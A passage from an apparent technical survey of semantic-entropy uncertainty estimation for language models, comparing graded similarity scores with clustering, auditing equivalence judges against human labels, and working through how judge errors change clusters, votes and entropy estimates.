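Nikitin and colleagues first score the NLI label in each direction instead of using raw similarities as the matrix. They give 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, then add the two scores. Mutual entailment gives a weight of 2, and a date paired with its year gives 1.5. Two answers that are compatible but unrelated still get 1, which risks the same mistake as in the Athens example. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the weight as the number of directions in which entailment holds, which would leave such answers unlinked.

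The next step turns the graph into a heat kernel, K = e^(−tL), this time with L = D − W. Each entry of K is the amount of heat that reaches one answer when a unit of heat starts at another and spreads along the links for a time t. Two answers can therefore count as similar because both are linked to a third. The program then rescales K so that every answer has the same weight.

The setting t partly brings back the problem of the cutoff, because someone still has to decide how much a partial resemblance counts. The score changes smoothly, but the choice of t can change it considerably. With the launch-date weights, the entropy falls from 1.10 at t = 0.1 to 0.94 at t = 1 and 0.67 at t = 3, covering almost the whole range between splitting the 1998 answers and merging them. Nikitin and colleagues chose default settings by computing the entropy of artificial graphs with more and more links and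 avoiding values of t at which the entropy collapsed too quickly. These defaults worked about as well as settings tuned on labelled answers.

### Scores from pairwise similarities

Nguyen and colleagues consider kernels hard to interpret and work from the similarities themselves. Their score, semantic nearest neighbor entropy (SNNE), is

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ),

where f is the similarity of two answers, n is the number of answers, and τ controls how strongly close neighbours dominate. With τ = 1, the launch-date table gives −1.71. It would be −1.76 if the two 1998 answers were identical in meaning and −1.55 if they had nothing in common. Only the ranking of questions matters, so the negative values do no harm.

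SNNE also includes discrete semantic entropy as a special case. If f is τ ln(1/n) for answers in the same cluster and minus infinity for answers in different clusters, the inner sum for each answer equals the fraction of all answers that are in its cluster.

Nguyen and colleagues could have used entailment probabilities or embeddings for f, but their main results use ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure that Kuhn and colleagues used to grade answers. ROUGE-L beat both alternatives on summaries, though it is a surprising choice for a score meant to capture meaning, since it rates "not guilty" and "guilty" as fairly similar.

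### Soft communities

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, keep communities but let an answer belong to several. For each pair of answers, they multiply an embedding similarity by a two-way entailment score and take the square root, so two answers are strongly linked only if both scores are high. These links form a graph, whose Laplacian gives coordinates for each answer. A softmax then turns the coordinates into memberships that sum to 1, so an answer might belong 70% to one community and 30% to another.

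Each community gets an average embedding, weighted by membership. The program combines these averages into a matrix and computes its Rényi entropy,

U = (1/(1 − α)) ln Σ λᵢ^α,

which approaches von Neumann entropy as α approaches 1. A larger α puts more weight on the dominant meanings. Li and Du use α = 2.

Soft memberships gave an average AUROC of 0.809 for Llama 3.2 1B on four datasets, compared with 0.794 when each answer was assigned only to its strongest community. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of assigning each answer to one community fairly well. The choice of α mattered almost as much, with an α close to 1 lowering the average to 0.796. Li and Du chose α = 2 after trying six values on the same datasets they report, which somewhat favours their method.

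*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) proposes a simpler compromise. It clusters the embeddings in the ordinary way, then uses each answer's similarity to each cluster's centre to measure how strongly the answer supports that cluster.

### Head-to-head results

When Nikitin and colleagues introduced KLE in 2024, it beat semantic entropy in most of 60 combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 2 70B Chat, its AUROC was 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on BioASQ, compared with 0.77 and 0.75 for discrete semantic entropy. Later comparisons are less uniform. The following figures are average AUROCs:

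| Comparison | Discrete semantic entropy | KLE | Degree | Best graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 6 models, 5 datasets | 0.795 | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.820 (SNNE) |
| Li and Du, 4 models, 4 datasets | 0.797 | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.819 (soft communities) |
| Hoche and colleagues, 18 combinations, NLI judge | 0.612 | 0.677 | – | 0.682 (KLE, another kernel) |
| Hoche and colleagues, 18 combinations, trained encoder | 0.724 | 0.756 | – | 0.759 (entropy of cosines) |

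Nguyen and colleagues used the same five datasets as Nikitin and colleagues, yet KLE without token probabilities did not beat discrete semantic entropy for any of their six models. SNNE scored highest for all six, by one to four points.

There are two reasons for caution about that lead. First, Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with the reference, and SNNE also measures word overlap, so the label and the score share a bias toward particular wordings. Second, when τ is 100, the SNNE formula ranks questions almost exactly by average similarity, so it should perform like the plain average of ROUGE-L, one of the baselines. But for Phi-3-mini, SNNE scored 0.834 at that setting and the plain average scored 0.75. A difference in implementation probably explains the gap, and it could account for much of SNNE's advantage on questions.

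The results on summaries are more convincing, because hard clusters do fail there. Nguyen and colleagues used each score to reject uncertain summaries and expressed the resulting gain in quality as a fraction of the best possible gain. With quality measured by an embedding-based comparison, the fraction was 0.64 for SNNE, 0.56 for KLE and 0.37 for discrete semantic entropy.

Li and Du's comparison also favours graded scores, but the simple degree score provides much of the benefit, trailing soft communities by only half a point. It beat discrete semantic entropy by an average of 3.7 points on CoQA, where answers come from a conversation about a passage, but by only 0.6 on Natural Questions. The Laplacian eigenvalue score is also graded, but it averaged 0.782, below discrete semantic entropy.

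Graded similarity seems to help most when the judge is poor, which may explain why its advantage varies so much. In Hoche and colleagues' results on TriviaQA, KLE led discrete semantic entropy by 16 points with the NLI judge (0.747 against 0.583), but by only 1.5 points with their trained encoder, a better judge (0.855 against 0.840). Across all 18 combinations, using the encoder halved the gap, from 6.5 points to 3.2.

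*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks with three older open models and found none that worked on every task. The ranking of the scores changed almost completely from one task to another. Eccentricity based on contradiction was among the seven best scores on average, and the only one of the seven that compared sampled answers without using token probabilities. It was useful for short answers and long factual texts, but less useful for detecting claims that a supplied document doesn't support. Its success conflicts with Lin and colleagues' preference for entailment, so the best similarity measure probably depends on the task.

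### What a single number leaves out

Defenders of clusters can reply that people want more from repeated sampling than an uncertainty score. Clusters also provide an answer to return, a count users can read, and a probability for each meaning. "Two of three answers named 1998" is easy to understand and check. Users can't work out which years the model named from a von Neumann entropy of 0.85, and many different sets of answers could produce that value. Raveendran and colleagues defend explicit clusters on similar grounds.

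A similarity of 0.8 could also mean several things: that two answers share most of their content, that they are related in topic, or that the judge is uncertain whether they match. Only shared content fits the argument about Olympia and Greece. Nikitin and colleagues let "similarity" include broad relatedness, even between antonyms. In their illustration, a model whose answers include "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace" gets a lower uncertainty score because the two are close. But if the question has only one correct name, a model whose answers are split between two mathematicians is just as uncertain as one whose answers are split between a mathematician and a painter. The protein variants KRAS G12C and G12D are also closely related, and confusing them is the sort of error that semantic entropy should catch.

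Removing the cutoff doesn't remove the judge's mistakes. *Position* (2026) argues that most uncertainty scores for language models, including KLE, amount to clustering and are only as valid as the grouping beneath them. Suppose three answers contradict one another, but an encoder gives every pair a similarity of 0.91, the average that Hoche and colleagues measured for contradictory pairs. The von Neumann entropy is then 0.27, although three different answers should give 1.10. If the encoder scores paraphrases higher still, a strict cutoff can separate the three answers, but the entropy of the raw similarities stays low.

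### Selecting an answer from graded similarities

A graded method can choose an answer to return only if it scores each answer as well as the question. KLE scores only the question. The degree score covers both, so a program can return the answer with the highest degree, which is the one most similar on average to the others. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes an equivalent measure among its uncertainty scores, the average dissimilarity of one answer to the rest. Eccentricity also scores each answer, by its distance from the centre.

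The most central answer need not be the most common one. Suppose two samples give 1 October 1998, two give 3 March 1998, and one gives only the year. Let identical answers have a similarity of 1, a date and its year 0.75, and the two dates 0. Each full date has a degree of 2.75, while "1998" has a degree of 4 and is chosen even though only one sample gave it. That is reasonable if the user wanted the year, since all five samples support it, but if the user wanted the day, the program has returned the least specific answer.

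Direct evidence on response selection is limited. In Embedding-Based Agreement's tests on maths problems, returning the response closest to the overall centre matched clustering for Llama but did worse for Qwen. The overall centre can fall between two groups of responses, and computing the centre within the largest cluster prevents responses in other clusters from shifting it.

Assigning a probability to each meaning requires some kind of grouping. Li and Du's method comes close, because the average membership in a community works like a cluster's share of the answers. However, it uses the same number of communities for every question, so a community need not correspond to one meaning. A community's average embedding is also a vector, so a program would still have to find the nearest sampled answer to represent it as text. Nikitin and colleagues tested KLE-c, a variant that forms ordinary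 clusters first and then measures how similar they are to one another. It keeps the readable groups and gives less weight to differences between closely related ones, but the heat kernel over individual answers performed better in their tests.

A program can also use clusters to choose the reply and a graded score to measure uncertainty. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that semantic entropy, the Laplacian scores and kernel entropy can all come from one table of entailment probabilities, and combines them into a single confidence score. However, completing the table requires an NLI judge to compare every pair of answers, which takes many more comparisons than Kuhn and colleagues' clustering algorithm when the answers have only a few meanings. Computing the eigenvalues adds negligible work by comparison.

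## How often equivalence judgments disagree with people, and on what

Clustering depends on an equivalence judge, and the simplest way to test a judge is to have people label the same answers. On short factual answers, judges match human labels roughly 90% to 95% of the time. Agreement depends on which answers the researchers picked and who labelled them, and it can fall sharply when the answers are badly formed.

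### Accuracy on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples from each of their two datasets and compared the labels with the judgments of DeBERTa, an NLI model. The model's judgments matched the labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.3% on CoQA. (Their main text gives 95.5% for CoQA, but no whole number out of 300 produces that figure.) With 300 labels per dataset, the margin of error is two to three points either way. Accuracy was only 61% on 100 hand-labelled judgments of answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, many of which were nonsensical.

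Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs really match. If 90% of them do, a judge that always answers "same" is right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The judge that always answers "same" gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge gets 1. Kuhn and colleagues give only accuracy. Their ten CoQA samples formed fewer than two clusters on average, so most pairs probably matched, and always answering "same" might also have scored well.

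Farquhar and colleagues put the figures for GPT-3.5's agreement with human raters in a supplement. OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, so anyone who repeats the method needs to use another model and check its judgments against human ratings.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompted language model to cluster answers and cites audits in which clustering was about 94% accurate on short factual questions.

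Most recent audits concern grading, in which the judge compares an answer with a reference:

- *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific documents, compared a prompted judge with human reviewers on 200 answers. They agreed on 184 (92%), with a kappa of 0.80.
- *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested a judge on 500 facts and found it 92% accurate for short answers and 94% for long ones.
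- *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared two recent open models with strict string matching on 1,770 outcomes. They agreed on 96.6% and 95.9%. Most of the disagreements arose because the string matcher could not read the response, for example when the answer was in bold type. Among responses it could read, both models agreed with it 98.2% of the time.

The last comparison is with exact string matching rather than human judgments, so it mainly shows that the models rarely reject an exact match. Grading is also easier than clustering in one respect, because the reference answer shows how much detail the question requires.

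A judge that works on one kind of answer may fail on another. *PEDANTS* (2024) found that exact matching agreed well with people on two datasets of short answers, but poorly on harder datasets. Prometheus 2, a language model trained to grade against long reference answers, did better than exact matching on long answers but often misjudged simple ones. For example, it marked "No." wrong when the reference was "No".

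### Comparing whole clusterings

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares the clusters with clusters made by a person. It uses POTATO, a set of 131 questions, such as "Name a continent on Earth", that each have several correct answers. GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and one annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

The comparison uses three measures. Pairwise agreement is the fraction of answer pairs on which the method and the person agree, whether they put the two answers together or apart. The Fowlkes–Mallows index ignores pairs that both keep apart:

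FMI = TP / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)),

where TP counts the pairs that both put together, FP counts false merges and FN counts false splits. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much the method's clusters reveal about the person's, from 0 for nothing to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose ten answers to "Name a planet with rings" consist of eight for Saturn, one for Jupiter and one for Uranus. One method puts all ten in a single cluster. Another separates the three planets but splits the Saturn answers into two groups of four.

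| Clustering | Pairwise agreement | FMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten answers together | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Saturn answers split in half | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The method that merged everything scores higher on FMI because most pairs do belong together. It scores zero on NMI because a single cluster contains no information about which planet an answer names. The two methods have almost the same pairwise agreement.

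These are the results for the POTATO questions on which the annotator found more than one meaning:

| Method | Pairwise agreement | FMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | **0.72** |
| Mutual entailment, NLI model | **0.85** | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| DBSCAN on embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| DBSCAN on embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | **0.87** | 0.68 |
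| DBSCAN on embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

A different method scores best on each measure, because the methods make different mixes of errors and the measures penalise those errors differently. The differences between the top scores are also small for a comparison based on 131 questions and one annotator. But the widest radius is clearly too loose, since its moderate FMI and very low NMI resemble the scores of the single cluster in the planet example.

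The embedding results depend on choosing a good radius, which a user would have to do without the annotator's labels. The answers were also at most a few words long, so the comparison reveals little about sentences or paragraphs.

*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) tested a judge on whole lists. Two experts read 100 lists of five responses about images, grouped each list by meaning and gave it a confidence score based on the groups, settling their differences by discussion. The judge gave the same score as the experts for 66% of the lists and came within one point for 91%. The 66% can be consistent with higher pairwise figures, because five responses form ten pairs. A judge that is right on 96% of pairs, with independent errors, would get all ten right about 66% of the time.

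### False merges and false splits

Few audits report the two kinds of error separately, although a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge makes only one kind. *SECA* (2025), which searches for rewordings of a question that cause a model to answer wrongly, separates them. A language model checks whether each rewording still asks the same thing, and two people reviewed its verdicts. The checker accepted every rewording that either person accepted, so it made no false splits. One person rejected 23% of the rewordings it had accepted, and the other rejected 32%.

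*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found far fewer false merges. People reviewed 1,072 pairs of question wordings that an automatic check had accepted as equivalent, and agreed that 96.9% to 98.0% were equivalent, depending on the dataset. Because every pair had already passed the check, the reviewers could not find false splits. *SECA* searched for wordings that change a model's answer, which probably explains much of the difference, because such a search tends to find wordings that subtly change the question. Both audits covered questions rather than answers, so their rates may not apply to clustering answers.

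A smaller judge may also be stricter. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model differed from a 235-billion-parameter one by 1.4% in accuracy on average. In most cases the smaller model was more conservative, rejecting correct answers that were reworded in less obvious ways. In clustering, this would put answers with the same meaning into separate clusters.

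Whether a method mostly merges different answers or separates equivalent ones also depends on the kind of text. In Hoche and colleagues' tests on pairs with known relations, a sentence encoder scored contradictory answers as similar, while an NLI model failed to match short and long versions of the same answer. Bouchard and colleagues found that an NLI model mostly made false merges on computer programs. An error rate measured on one kind of text is therefore not enough to predict even which kind of error to expect on another.

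### Causes of error

Extra detail is a common cause of false splits. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a model that was asked for the capital of Australia. In several samples it correctly named Canberra but added invented history and statistics. The short answers didn't entail these additions, so the mutual entailment test put the answers in separate clusters, and the entropy rose almost to its maximum. The NLI model had applied the test correctly, but the test was too strict for the question. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each response before clustering.

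The same project found that putting the question in front of each answer, as Kuhn and colleagues do, can make the judgments worse. Its general-purpose NLI model had not been trained on text in that format and gave low entailment scores even to nearly identical answers. The judge in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, which was trained with questions, was slightly more accurate with the question than without it (90.7% against 89.3%).

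Numbers and dates cause both missed matches and false ones. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb and colleagues (2026) found that NLI models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", but may treat 20 December 1988 and 19 December 1988 as the same date. Before clustering, the researchers convert numbers to digits and dates to one standard format. Units need similar treatment. In *Tomayto, Tomahto*, one answer gives sea level rise as 50–140 cm and another as 0.5–1.4 m, which are equal but share no words.

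Names can mislead a judge that relies on shared words. In the same dataset, "P is not equal to NP" has a word-overlap score of 0.84 with "NP is not equal to co-NP", although they are different claims in complexity theory. In another pair, "secondary school" means the same as "secondary school teachers" only because the question asks which teachers are retiring.

Embeddings are known to handle negation poorly, but people don't seem to disagree much about it. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, studied 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human entailment labels each. Negation, quantifiers such as "most", and related features explained only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagreed. The pairs came from a set chosen for low agreement, so the result may not hold for ordinary pairs.

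Whether to ignore hedges depends on what the clusters are for. Ignoring them, as the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* does, works if the clusters are used for a vote. But if the aim is to measure how often the model's answers contain hedges, "I guess it's Paris" and "It's Paris" should be in separate clusters.

Refusals are harder because two responses can decline to answer for different reasons. "I have no reliable information about this" does not entail "The question is too vague", though neither gives an answer. In the audits that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites, the most common error was splitting wordy refusals. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and a human annotator disagreed in 16% of cases about whether a response was a refusal. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the model labelled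 the response a refusal and the person did not.

Reported speech can make an answer appear to assert something it only mentions. "Many people think the capital is Sydney, but it is Canberra" agrees with "Canberra", although it mentions the claim that Sydney is the capital. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found this mistake in a multi-agent system, where the judge treated an agent's report of a teammate's error as the agent's own false claim. New runs separated assertions from mentions, but one of the main conclusions still depended on the judge and prompt.

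Answers with several claims can agree in part. In *Tomayto, Tomahto*, the reference answer to a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency is "HIV/AIDS", and the raters accepted a candidate that added the use of immunosuppressive drugs. The shorter answer omits that second cause, so a test that requires entailment in both directions would separate the two. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem in biographies by testing one claim at a time, but then the clusters don't represent whole answers.

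### Is "1998" the same answer as "1 October 1998"?

Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB, a British satellite broadcaster, launched its digital service. Of the three samples they print, one gives 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. Their judge put the year and the full date in separate clusters, so the method flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, while entropy over token sequences did not flag it. On these three samples alone, discrete semantic entropy is 0.64 with two clusters and 0 if all three answers are grouped together.

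Farquhar and colleagues consider the clustering too sensitive here, but add that the distinction would be right in some contexts. For someone making a timeline by year, the three samples agree completely, so merging them is correct. It would be a false merge for a lawyer who needs to know whether the launch came before a contract signed in September 1998, because the lawyer could use the full date but not the year alone. If a program is going to return the full date with a confidence score, only two of the three samples support the day, and the third neither confirms nor contradicts it.

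In grading, the reference answer can determine how much detail an answer needs. Lamb and colleagues check the month and day only if the reference includes them. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* uses more lenient rules, which accept answers that contain more or less than the reference or are vague but correct. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* describes "The early Polish state" and "Poland" as identical in meaning, which a historian might dispute.

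No reference answer sets the level of detail for comparing sampled answers, so the designer has to choose one and state it in the judge's instructions. If the designer decides that different drugs of the same class count as one answer, for example, a doctor can check whether the judge followed that rule. *Calibrated?* argues that several medical groupings can be valid and gives this as one reason for not checking its clusters against human experts on a large scale, but telling annotators which grouping to apply would address that problem.

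### How far people agree with one another

*Tomayto, Tomahto* shows that people can agree closely on whether two answers are equivalent. Its raters judged pairs of answers that did not match exactly, and rated 55% of them equivalent. Two random ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.84. This agreement depended on careful instructions. A shorter version of the task had caused frequent confusion, and the researchers avoided the word "equivalence" because people interpret it differently.

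The judge they trained on these ratings was about 90% accurate, close to the rate at which two people agreed. If each pair has one correct label and raters err independently and equally often, an agreement rate of 92% means that each rater is right about 96% of the time. A perfect judge would then also score about 96% against a single rater. Kuhn and colleagues' 95.3% on CoQA may therefore be close to what a perfect judge would score against their labels, although their raters may have agreed more or less often than this.

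The choice of annotator can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of judge. In *SECA*, the same checker's verdicts were 86.5% accurate against one annotator's labels and 80.8% against the other's. Many comparisons between judges involve differences smaller than this 5.7-point gap.

Adding annotators reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but earlier research cited by Choi found that disagreement about entailment persists. For one pair in Choi's data, 100 people judged whether "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" entails "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Of these, 25 chose entailment, 49 chose neutral and 26 chose contradiction. If the most common label were treated as correct, a judge that chose either of the other two would be marked wrong, even though about a quarter of the people agreed with it.

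Models and people may also differ in how readily they accept what a text implies. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, tested two models on 30 sentences. The models were more cautious than people about unstated inferences in social situations, while people became more cautious in short, factual contexts. The study is small and doesn't test clustering, but it suggests that a model that agrees with people on trivia could judge equivalence too strictly on personal advice, where much of an answer's meaning is implied.

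## How wrong judgments change the clusters, the vote and the entropy

An equivalence judge compares two answers at a time, but the clusters depend on many of these verdicts. A judge that is right about 95% of pairs can therefore cluster a set of ten answers incorrectly more than half the time. The harm from these errors depends on the rule that turns verdicts into clusters and on whether the errors are random or repeatedly affect the same answers.

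### Verdicts that contradict one another

Suppose a model is asked three times for the home country of the railway engineer George Stephenson, and answers "England", "Britain" and "the United Kingdom". A judge might accept "England" and "Britain" as the same answer, and also "Britain" and "the United Kingdom", but reject "England" and "the United Kingdom". No grouping agrees with all three verdicts, because they violate the transitivity of sameness of meaning.

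Kuhn and colleagues concede in an appendix that their judge is slightly "soft". It sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so there may be no unique set of clusters. They noticed no problem in practice, because the clusters usually looked clear-cut when they inspected the output. But their algorithm skips many pairs, so a contradiction can easily go unnoticed.

There are three simple rules for forming clusters from such verdicts. The program can compare each new answer with the first member of each cluster, as Kuhn and colleagues do. It can link every matching pair and take the connected components, as *VISTA* does. Or it can require every pair within a cluster to match. The rules treat the Stephenson answers differently:

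| Rule | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First member, "Britain" comes first | All three together | 0 |
| First member, "England" comes first | "England" with "Britain"; "the United Kingdom" alone | 0.64 |
| First member, "the United Kingdom" comes first | "The United Kingdom" with "Britain"; "England" alone | 0.64 |
| Connected components | All three together | 0 |
| Every pair must match | "Britain" with one of the others; the third alone | 0.64 |

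With the first-member rule, the same answers and verdicts can make the model look certain or uncertain, depending only on which answer the program processes first. Connected components do not depend on the order, but they group "England" with "the United Kingdom" even though the judge rejected that pair. Requiring every pair in a cluster to match keeps the two apart, but the program must then break a tie to place "Britain" with one or the other.

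### Ten answers with independent errors

Take ten answers, six with one meaning and four with another, so that the correct entropy over the cluster shares is 0.67. Suppose that the judge wrongly accepts 5% of pairs with different meanings and misses 10% of pairs with the same meaning, and that every verdict is independent of the others. (Audits on short answers found overall error rates of about this size.)

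There are 24 pairs with one answer from each group. The probability that the judge gets all of them right is 0.95²⁴, or 29%, so the chance of at least one false link is 71%. With connected components, a single false link merges all ten answers into one cluster and cuts the entropy from 0.67 to 0.

The first-member rule is much less sensitive to false links. If one of the six comes first, the program compares each of the four with that answer and misplaces 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 answers on average. (Over random orders the average is 0.24, because sometimes one of the four comes first.) One misplaced answer changes the split from 6–4 to 7–3 and lowers the entropy only to 0.61.

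Missed matches have the opposite effect. With the first-member rule, the six answers stay together only if all five later ones match the first, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. If one splits off, the entropy rises to 0.94. Connected components almost never split the six, because an answer that misses one match is nearly always linked through another. If every pair must match, the six stay together only if all 15 verdicts within the group are right, which has a probability of 21%.

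| Rule | Effect of 5% false matches | Chance that the six stay together with 10% missed matches | Chance of perfect clusters with both kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member (one of the six comes first) | 0.2 answers misplaced on average | 59% | 35% |
| Connected components | 71% chance of a link that merges the groups | Over 99.9% | 29% |
| Every pair must match | The groups merge only if all 24 verdicts are wrong | 21% | At most 11% |

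The two methods usually fail in opposite directions, which the last column does not show. Connected components usually produce an entropy of 0 when they fail, so the model looks certain when it is not, while the every-pair rule usually makes the model look too uncertain. Even a false match can raise the entropy under the every-pair rule. If one answer from each group pairs up early, later answers rarely match both, so they form new clusters. This may produce clusters of two, five and three answers, with an entropy of 1.03. For a system that warns users about unreliable answers, a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed warning.

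Drawing more samples makes connected components less reliable. Twenty answers split twelve to eight have 96 pairs across the groups, which raises the chance of at least one false link to 99%. Even with ten answers, the false-match rate would have to be below about 0.44% to keep that chance under 10%. With the first-member rule, the expected fraction of misplaced answers stays the same as the sample grows.

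*VISTA* takes this risk with larger sets, because it pools ten responses from each of six models before clustering them. If the 60 responses had two meanings with 30 responses each, there would be 900 pairs across the groups, and a false-match rate of 0.1% would give a 59% chance of merging all 60 into one cluster. *VISTA* flags a model when its responses are uniform and differ from those of the other models. If false links put all 60 responses in one cluster, no model would differ from the rest, and *VISTA* would miss any suspicious case. Four annotators reviewed the 142 cases that *VISTA* flagged and confirmed 137 by majority vote, but they did not review the cases it left unflagged, so its recall is unknown.

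### How errors change a vote

Clustering errors are more likely to change the winner of a vote when the lead is small. Suppose nine samples answer the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Three are just "Charles Darwin", two name Darwin in a sentence that adds the year 1859, and four are "Alfred Russel Wallace". Darwin should win by five votes to four. But strict mutual entailment separates the two answers that give the year from the three that don't, so Wallace wins with four votes and the entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.06.

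Independent errors can also change the vote. With the first-member rule and 10% missed matches, five differently worded correct answers have a 29% chance of losing exactly one member, which ties the vote with four identical wrong answers, and a 5% chance of losing two or more, which loses the vote. The wrong answers stay together because any sensible judge matches identical strings. False splits therefore favor meanings that the model always words the same way over meanings that it words in many ways.

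A false merge can also make a wrong answer win the vote. If four samples are correct and the other six divide equally between two different mistakes, the correct answer wins by four to three. Merging the two mistakes creates a cluster of six, so the program returns a wrong answer. If all the answers merge, the winning cluster no longer identifies a meaning. In the example with six answers against four, a random pick from the merged cluster would have the majority meaning only 60% of the time.

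Voting and measuring uncertainty can require different clustering rules. Splitting one answer off a group of eight doesn't change the winner of a vote when there are only two other answers, but it does change the entropy. A misplaced answer can also decide a close vote while barely changing the entropy.

### Estimating entropy without forming clusters

If the judge's error rates are known, it is possible to correct for them without deciding which answers belong together. Suppose again that the judge accepts 90% of true matches and 5% of false ones, and that a model gives one meaning 60% of the time and another 40%. Two random answers then share a meaning with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so over many samples the judge accepts

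0.05 + 0.85 × 0.52 = 49.2%

of pairs. Working backwards from 49.2% gives 0.52, then the shares 0.6 and 0.4, then an entropy of 0.67. With the same verdicts, connected components would usually have given 0.

In *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, Yu and Liu (2026) work out how accurate any method of this kind can be. They assume that a language model gives n answers with at most K meanings, and that the judge accepts each pair with probability q + Δ if the two answers share a meaning and q if they do not. They also assume that the verdicts are independent once the meanings are fixed, and that q and Δ are known. In the example above, q is 0.05 and Δ is 0.85.

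Their estimator starts by rescaling each verdict A, which is 1 for "same" and 0 for "different":

X = (A − q)/Δ.

X averages 1 for pairs of answers that share a meaning and 0 for pairs that do not. Averaging X over all pairs therefore estimates P₂, the probability that two random answers share a meaning. For three answers, multiplying X for the first and second by X for the second and third estimates P₃, the probability that all three share a meaning. Continuing up to K answers gives enough information to recover the shares of all the meanings, and therefore the entropy. The method cannot decide a vote, because it does not identify which share belongs to which answer.

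Yu and Liu focus on weak judges, for which nΔ² is close to zero. According to related work they cite, if there are at most three meanings, no method can then identify an individual answer's meaning better than guessing the most common one. The entropy can still be estimated, because the average over many pairs contains information that the verdicts on any single answer don't.

For example, with 100 answers, three possible meanings, Δ = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the judge accepts 55% of true matches and 50% of false ones, which is barely better than chance. Each rescaled verdict is then either 10 or −10, although the quantity it estimates is 0 or 1. The product of two rescaled verdicts is 100 or −100. Averaging all 485,100 such products gives an estimate of P₃ with a standard error of roughly 0.14 or more, which is still large for a probability.

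The quantity that determines how well the entropy can be estimated is

N = nᴷ Δ²ᴷ⁻².

Here N = 100³ × 0.05⁴ = 6.25, which acts as an effective sample size. With a weak judge and no rare meanings, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, instead of the 1/n that would apply if someone could read the meanings directly. N falls quickly as the number of possible meanings grows. With the same answers and the same Δ, it is 1.56 for four meanings and 0.39 for five.

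For three meanings and this Δ, N reaches 1 at about 54 answers and nΔ² reaches 1 at 400. Roughly between these two numbers of answers, the entropy starts to become measurable, but the individual answers cannot yet be sorted reliably.

### Why rare meanings are harder

The entropy is much harder to estimate when some of the meanings may be rare. A model whose three meanings have probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.112. A model with only two meanings, with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, has an entropy of 0.098, which is about an eighth lower. But the probability that two random answers match is 0.9606 for the first model and 0.9608 for the second, and a noisy judge cannot measure a difference that small.

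Yu and Liu turn this into exact rates. They call a meaning rare if its probability may fall below a fixed threshold, and they study the minimax risk, which is the smallest worst-case squared error that any estimator can achieve. Up to constant factors, and never above a constant, it is:

| Meanings that may be rare | Order of the squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1/N |
| One | (ln(e + N))²/N |
| s, where s is at least 2 | N^(−1/s) |

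With three meanings, N grows with the cube of the number of answers. Increasing the number of answers from 100 to about 126 halves the squared error if no meaning is rare. If two may be rare, halving it takes an increase from 100 to about 159. Yu and Liu prove that no method can improve on these rates when the judge is weak enough, and that their estimator achieves them without needing the number of rare meanings as an input.

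The rates show how fast the error shrinks but not how large it is, because they leave out constants. Those constants matter at N = 6.25, where the formula gives 0.77 for one rare meaning and 0.40 for two, even though allowing a second rare meaning cannot make the problem easier. The rates also describe the worst case, and a confident model, with one dominant answer and a few rare alternatives, comes close to it.

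### Errors that depend on the pair

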